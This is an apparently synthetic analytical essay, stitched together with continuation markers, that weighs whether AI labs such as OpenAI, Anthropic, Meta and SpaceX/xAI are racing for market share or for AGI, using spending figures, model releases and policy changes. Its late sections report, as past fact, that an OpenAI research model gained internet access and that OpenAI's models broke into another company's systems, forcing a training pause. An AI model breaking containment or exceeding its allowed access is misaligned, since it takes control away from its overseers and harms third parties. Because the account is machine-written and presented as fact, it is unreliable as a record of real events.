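| Meta | $115–135 billion of capital spending, forecast in January for 2026 | $201 billion in 2025 | 57–67% |
| Anthropic | Nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion in the same quarter | Just under 60% |
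| Alphabet | $175–185 billion of capital spending, forecast in February for 2026 | $403 billion in 2025 | 43–46% |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates OpenAI's planned spending in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and The Next Web reported OpenAI's revenue in November. Josh You gives Anthropic's spending in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and EconoTimes reports Anthropic's revenue in *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

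A company in either race might spend this much. If it kept spending after its revenue disappointed, that would be better evidence of which race it was in. Anthropic came closest to this in the third quarter. In the second quarter it had taken in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Three months later its revenue was 47% higher, but its computing bill was up by more than 70%. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had returned to an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. But Anthropic had probably signed most of those contracts before it knew that growth would slow, so the loss looks more like a bad forecast than a decision to give up profit for speed.

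OpenAI's computing plans have grown along with the revenue it expects. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company gave investors a computing target of $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July. Over the same months, its projected cash burn fell to $278 billion, so OpenAI must have expected customers to pay for much of the extra capacity. A company racing for customers would plan this way, but a lab that wanted to reach AGI first would also buy more computers if customers were paying.

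Meta's spending is harder to explain by present demand, because it has no large cloud business that rents computers to customers. Its advertising does benefit from AI, but a company that cared only about next year's advertising would be unlikely to spend about 60% of its revenue on capital projects. Its leaders must be betting on something that doesn't exist yet, which could be superintelligence or just the AI assistants and glasses Zuckerberg has described.

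### How OpenAI divides its computers

How a company divides its computing power is more informative than the total, because research and customer use compete for the same chips. There are decent estimates of this split for only one of the five companies, OpenAI.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training and about $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). Epoch based the figures on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. By this estimate, nearly three quarters of the computing money went to research and training, and most of that paid for experiments rather than the final training of released models.

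By 2025 OpenAI's spending was split roughly evenly between research and serving users, though a separate analysis by Epoch AI puts inference at 40%. Epoch describes OpenAI's 2026 budget as roughly triple the 2025 one, so the 2025 budget was about $17 billion. If the split was even, research spending rose from $5 billion to about $8.5 billion in a year, and spending on serving users from $1.8 billion to about $8.5 billion.

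Most of OpenAI's extra computing power therefore went to people using ChatGPT and its other products. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI was racing for market share, because it was serving around a billion people by then, and inference for paying customers brings in money that can fund research. Half is still a very large share for research. A company that only wanted to profit from its existing chatbot would use much less, although it would soon lose customers if rivals' models kept improving.

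OpenAI's choices during a shortage are better evidence of its priorities than the yearly average. In spring 2025, a new image generator in ChatGPT was so popular that the company ran short of chips. Altman later said that OpenAI had done "a lot of unnatural things" to cope, including borrowing computing capacity from its researchers. A company that put AGI first would have made users wait for their images instead. But the shortage was brief and viral products are rare, so OpenAI may have thought it could return the capacity later.

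### Renting computers to rivals

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for most of Colossus 1, the first of xAI's giant data centres in Memphis. A month later Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) put the Google deal's total at about US$30 billion (the headline is in Singapore dollars). At full price the two leases would bring in about $26 billion a year. Morales (2026) pointed out in *Google signs $920M monthly compute deal with SpaceX* that this is more than SpaceX earned from Starlink, rocket launches and AI combined in 2025.

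A company set on reaching superintelligence first would be very reluctant to strengthen the leading labs and leave its own with less computing power, as SpaceX was doing. Anthropic and Google were both ahead of SpaceX's lab, xAI, and Epoch estimated that xAI had the least computing power of the five labs at the end of 2025, about a third as much as OpenAI.

SpaceX also had more ordinary reasons to rent out its computers. According to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026), xAI had filled Colossus 1 with several generations of chips, which made it hard to train Grok there. xAI moved the work to a second site, Colossus 2, and much of the first stood idle. Eight co-founders had also left xAI, and by mid-May its pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a model, had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five. A lab in that condition may be unable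 to use all its computers, in which case it would lose little by renting them out.

The rent could also help xAI later. Anthropic alone pays $15 billion a year, more than the $12.7 billion that SpaceX's AI unit spent on capital projects in 2025. Musk could accept a stronger rival now in exchange for a much larger data centre in two years. But that is a poor trade if he believes his own forecast that AI will be smarter than any human by 2027, because the race might be over by then.

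Musk called the arrangement short-term and said SpaceX might take the capacity back. SpaceX's later conduct doesn't fit this well. Anthropic's original lease was worth up to $45 billion through May 2029, according to InterCapital, an investment research firm. By October, SpaceX and Anthropic had signed a series of deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, as Forlini reported from Anthropic's prospectus. In late November, Musk said that Google wanted more capacity as well. However, Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, and Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, found that Google can do the same from 2027.

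Suppose that 20% of companies racing to be first would rent out a large data centre to stronger rivals in SpaceX's position, and 70% of companies racing for revenue would. Both figures are guesses. Someone who started out thinking the two motives equally likely should then put the chance that SpaceX is racing to be first at about 22%. The gap between the two figures might be smaller, because SpaceX signed both leases shortly before selling shares and needed revenue to show investors. Musk may also have had a motive unrelated to money, since he has fought OpenAI for years and might rather see Anthropic win than Altman.

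Google's position is even odder, because it rents computers from one competitor while supplying another. It told reporters that its lease with SpaceX would help it meet customers' demand, yet it has agreed to sell Anthropic more than $100 billion of computing capacity. If Alphabet's leaders put AGI first, they could have kept those chips for Google DeepMind. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and would profit if Anthropic won, but that profit would do little to help Google DeepMind reach AGI first. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that suppliers who compete with it may "prioritize their own compute needs".

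### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. It gave selected organizations, around 40 by one count, access so they could repair their systems first. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public.

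The delay was longer than it looked. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had had models of this class since February. He estimated that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic hasn't published an estimate in dollars. If an earlier release would have raised its revenue by a tenth (an invented figure) over those four months, it gave up roughly $1 billion.

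A company that mainly wanted market share would be less likely to accept that loss. But the delay fits a race to be first, because Anthropic could use the model for its own research while customers waited. Its rules did little to prevent this. Nathan Calvin complained that the company's "frontier compliance framework", a set of weaker rules that supplements its scaling policy, has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Calvin also noted that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, according to Mowshowitz.

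If Anthropic had held Mythos back purely to get ahead, it would have had little reason to share it with outside organizations or to release it as soon as the safeguards were ready. Concern for safety explains those choices better. Anthropic may also have lacked the computers to serve a large new model to everyone, since it signed its first SpaceX lease only a month before the general release.

Some critics thought the warnings were advertising. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathized with them, because Anthropic released a version of the supposedly dangerous model only two months after announcing it. The announcement certainly helped Anthropic's reputation for building powerful models. But the danger was real. Masnick (2026) thought the truth lay somewhere between hype and proper caution, and had heard from people in the industry that Mythos was good at its job, if not magical.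 Three days after the June release, Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, because the Trump administration had put export controls on them. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told the government that somebody had found a way around the safeguards.

As a precaution, Anthropic at first sent some requests to a weaker model without telling users, and it changed this practice only after criticism, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. Security at the April launch was also worse than the warnings implied. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to get into Mythos on the day of the announcement.

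Other labs also have models that they don't sell. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft mentioned models built only for internal use, and the model that led OpenAI to pause in September was a research model. Every lab needs some time to test a new model, so having an unsold model is weak evidence that a lab wants to arrive first. Holding back its best model for a year after finishing the safety tests would be much stronger evidence, but no company is known to have done that.

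### ChatGPT's "code red" and advertising

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many tests, and Google's chatbot was gaining users quickly. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He told them to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and to delay other work, including advertising, shopping and health agents, and an assistant called Pulse. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks. The newspaper interpreted the code red as Altman taking sides in a long argument within OpenAI between people who wanted a popular product and people who wanted research breakthroughs.

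The memo is decent evidence that OpenAI cares a lot about market share. Google had threatened both OpenAI's research lead and its user base, and Altman responded mainly by improving the chatbot. But most of the projects he delayed were products too, so the delays may have had little effect on researchers working towards AGI. OpenAI also can't pay for research if ChatGPT fails. The company had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and investors might not cover such losses if users were leaving.

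OpenAI only postponed advertising. Altman called it a last resort in 2024, but in February 2026 the company began testing ads for Americans using the free version of ChatGPT or its cheapest subscription. OpenAI needs the money, so the ads mostly show that subscriptions weren't bringing in enough. If it didn't need the money, they would be strong evidence of a race for market share, because ads help AGI research only by paying for it.

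Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned on the day the advertising tests began. She wrote in the *New York Times* that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising gave the company a reason to exploit these disclosures, much as Facebook had done with its users. OpenAI has promised that advertisers will neither influence ChatGPT's answers nor see people's conversations. Hitzig worried mainly about later years, when the company would depend on advertising and keeping such promises would cost it money. If she is right, OpenAI could gradually come to protect advertising revenue for its own sake rather than as a way to fund research, whatever its leaders intended in 2026.

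Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements and bought Super Bowl airtime to mock the idea of ads in chatbots. It gave up little by making that promise, because it earns most of its money from businesses.

### Meta's move to closed models

In July 2024, Zuckerberg explained why Meta let anyone download its Llama models. Selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, he wrote, so giving them away didn't reduce its revenue, and Meta would benefit if everyone built on its technology. In April 2026, Meta's new superintelligence lab released its first model, Muse Spark, but didn't make the weights available to download.

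If Meta had lost nothing by giving its models away, as Zuckerberg argued in 2024, closing them suggests that it now had something to protect, perhaps a technical lead that rivals could copy or future sales of the model. Future sales are the more likely reason, because Meta had no lead over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google at the time, although Chinese labs had learned a good deal from Llama. Safety is another possible reason, which Zuckerberg had raised in 2025.

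By August Meta was giving away a smaller model and promising the weights of a stronger one. Software companies often give away a basic product to attract users and charge for the best one. A lab that feared helping rivals reach superintelligence would have had more reason to release nothing, so Meta's return to open models also suggests it was seeking market share.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

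Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 the department insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the department declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries.

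The $200 million contract was small, equal to only about four days of Anthropic's revenue even in the first quarter of 2026, when the company was earning much less than it does now. The label was far more dangerous, because military contractors might have to stop using Claude. Anthropic's executives told a court in March that the label could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. In its prospectus, Anthropic still warned that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, as Nolan reported.

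The courts have not settled the matter. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the label, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about something besides customers, but it doesn't suggest that they put arriving first above everything else. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of Anthropic's computing power and all do business with the Pentagon, so a broad enough ban could have damaged its research too. The company risked both customers and its chance of arriving first over two uses of its models that few of its other customers would have noticed.

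Anthropic's refusal turned out to have benefits. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, many people reacted angrily, and by the next day Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Altman later conceded that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Anthropic's revenue grew from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Its coding tools probably explain most of that growth, and nobody knows how much the refusal contributed.

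An act is evidence of a company's motives to the extent that its leaders expected it to be costly when they chose it, even if it proves profitable a year later. Anthropic's leaders might have hoped for some admiration, especially from their own staff, many of whom would have been furious if the company had given in. But they could hardly have counted on enough new customers to make up for a fight with the federal government. The refusal is therefore still a costly signal, though less costly than it looked in March.

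Amodei's list of costly decisions also includes some that are harder to interpret. Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control in September 2025, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The decision fits a wish to keep China from building powerful AI first, but it also makes Claude harder for Chinese competitors to copy. Constantin reports Amodei's complaint that rivals use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. If so, Anthropic is losing some customers to prevent a harm that would mostly fall on people other than those customers, and it gains no research speed in return.

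Anthropic also recently gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If this means 5% of the whole company, the gift was worth about $50 billion at a market value of $1 trillion. But giving away shares doesn't slow Anthropic's research or turn away customers, so the gift doesn't help distinguish the two races.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

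OpenAI lost research time during this pause but almost no business, because ChatGPT stayed on sale. A company determined to be first, whatever the danger, would have looked for a way to keep training. OpenAI also paused without waiting for its rivals to do the same, whereas Anthropic's offer to slow down depends on its rivals pausing too.

The financial cost was probably modest. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $137 million a day. In August its most capable models had been using about a quarter of its computing power. If that share had not changed, leaving it idle for eleven days would have wasted about $380 million. But in August OpenAI's researchers found other uses for about 85% of the computing power that restrictions had freed. If they did as well in September, the waste was less than $60 million, about 0.1% of the year's computing budget. The delay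 may have mattered more. Eleven days is less than a fifth of the two-month lead that Zuckerberg considers incredibly valuable.

OpenAI also had little choice. Its models had broken into another company's systems in July, California's attorney general had opened an investigation, and OpenAI's agreement with the state required directors to consider only the mission on safety matters. A second escape could have brought lawsuits and much stricter regulation. A sensible company in either race would have stopped to repair its containment, so the pause mainly counts against the idea that OpenAI ignores danger altogether. A pause of several months that no accident had forced would be much stronger evidence.

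### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models' abilities advanced beyond its safety measures. The promise didn't depend on what other companies did. Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. According to *Time*, the company now promises to delay development only if its leaders think both that Anthropic is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also publishes safety roadmaps and grades itself against the goals in them.

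Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that promises to stop alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world would be no safer. Tech Trenches, a blog by an engineer who had recommended Anthropic to others, accepted that argument and found it alarming because it made sense. The company had kept its promise until competition made that a disadvantage, then removed it without anyone having to lie.

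The new condition is almost the reverse of OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop if a trustworthy rival was ahead, while Anthropic promises to slow down if it is ahead itself. A company that is ahead can delay by the length of its lead without falling behind, so Anthropic's promise still applies in the situation where it is easiest to fulfil. Like OpenAI's clause, it has little effect when several labs are roughly level, as they are now.

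Tech Trenches compares the policy's history with the company's value. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise, $183 billion in September 2025 while the promise still stood, $380 billion in the month it dropped the promise and $965 billion by the end of May. The blog does not claim that money caused the change. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic's models were becoming more capable over the same years. Greater capability would raise the company's value and also bring it closer to the point where it might have to pause.

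The revision makes it less likely that Anthropic would give up its place at the front for safety. It doesn't show which race Anthropic has in mind, because the company would lose customers as well as time if it paused. Kaplan's reason would suit a company that fears what its rivals would do with powerful AI, but it would equally suit one that fears losing sales to them.

It is hard to say whether the old promise would have forced a pause by now. In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR agreed with the conclusion, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one, but called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Under the old policy, critics could have asked why Anthropic was still training stronger models when METR found its safety case so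 weak. Anthropic can now reply that its policy doesn't commit it to stopping alone.

### The researchers who left

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 over safety concerns. On November 19, the day the company's shares began trading, he spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. He warned that the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI, according to Nolan. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had not abandoned its original aim of building AI around safety and people.

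An employee who quits two months before a record share sale, as Coxon did, gives up a very well-paid job and may forfeit stock. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he was sincere. It is weaker evidence that he was right, although researchers know things about a lab that outsiders don't. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so a few would probably leave in protest even if the company were fairly careful, and newspapers don't report on the thousands who stay. Those who stay, though, have a financial reason to think well of the company.

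Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The year before, OpenAI had promised his team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. *Fortune* reported that the team never received close to that share and that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI broke up the team when Leike left. Altman said Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

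The broken promise of computing power is more useful evidence than the complaint, because it was specific and reporters could check it. It shows that OpenAI's managers ranked this safety research below other uses of the same chips. Leike thought the chips went to products instead, which would suggest that OpenAI was racing for market share. But in 2024 nearly three quarters of OpenAI's computing budget went to research and training, so the safety team probably lost computing power to other researchers at least as often as to ChatGPT's users.

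The protesters outside Anthropic's office objected to something closer to a race to get there first. Former insiders at OpenAI have complained about products and advertising, while Anthropic's best-known defector complained about the speed of its research. If Anthropic's leaders cared only about customers, they would more likely have faced complaints about products and advertising than about research speed. However, the two sets of critics may simply have noticed what worried them most, and Coxon left more than two years after Leike, when self-improvement had become a much more immediate prospect.
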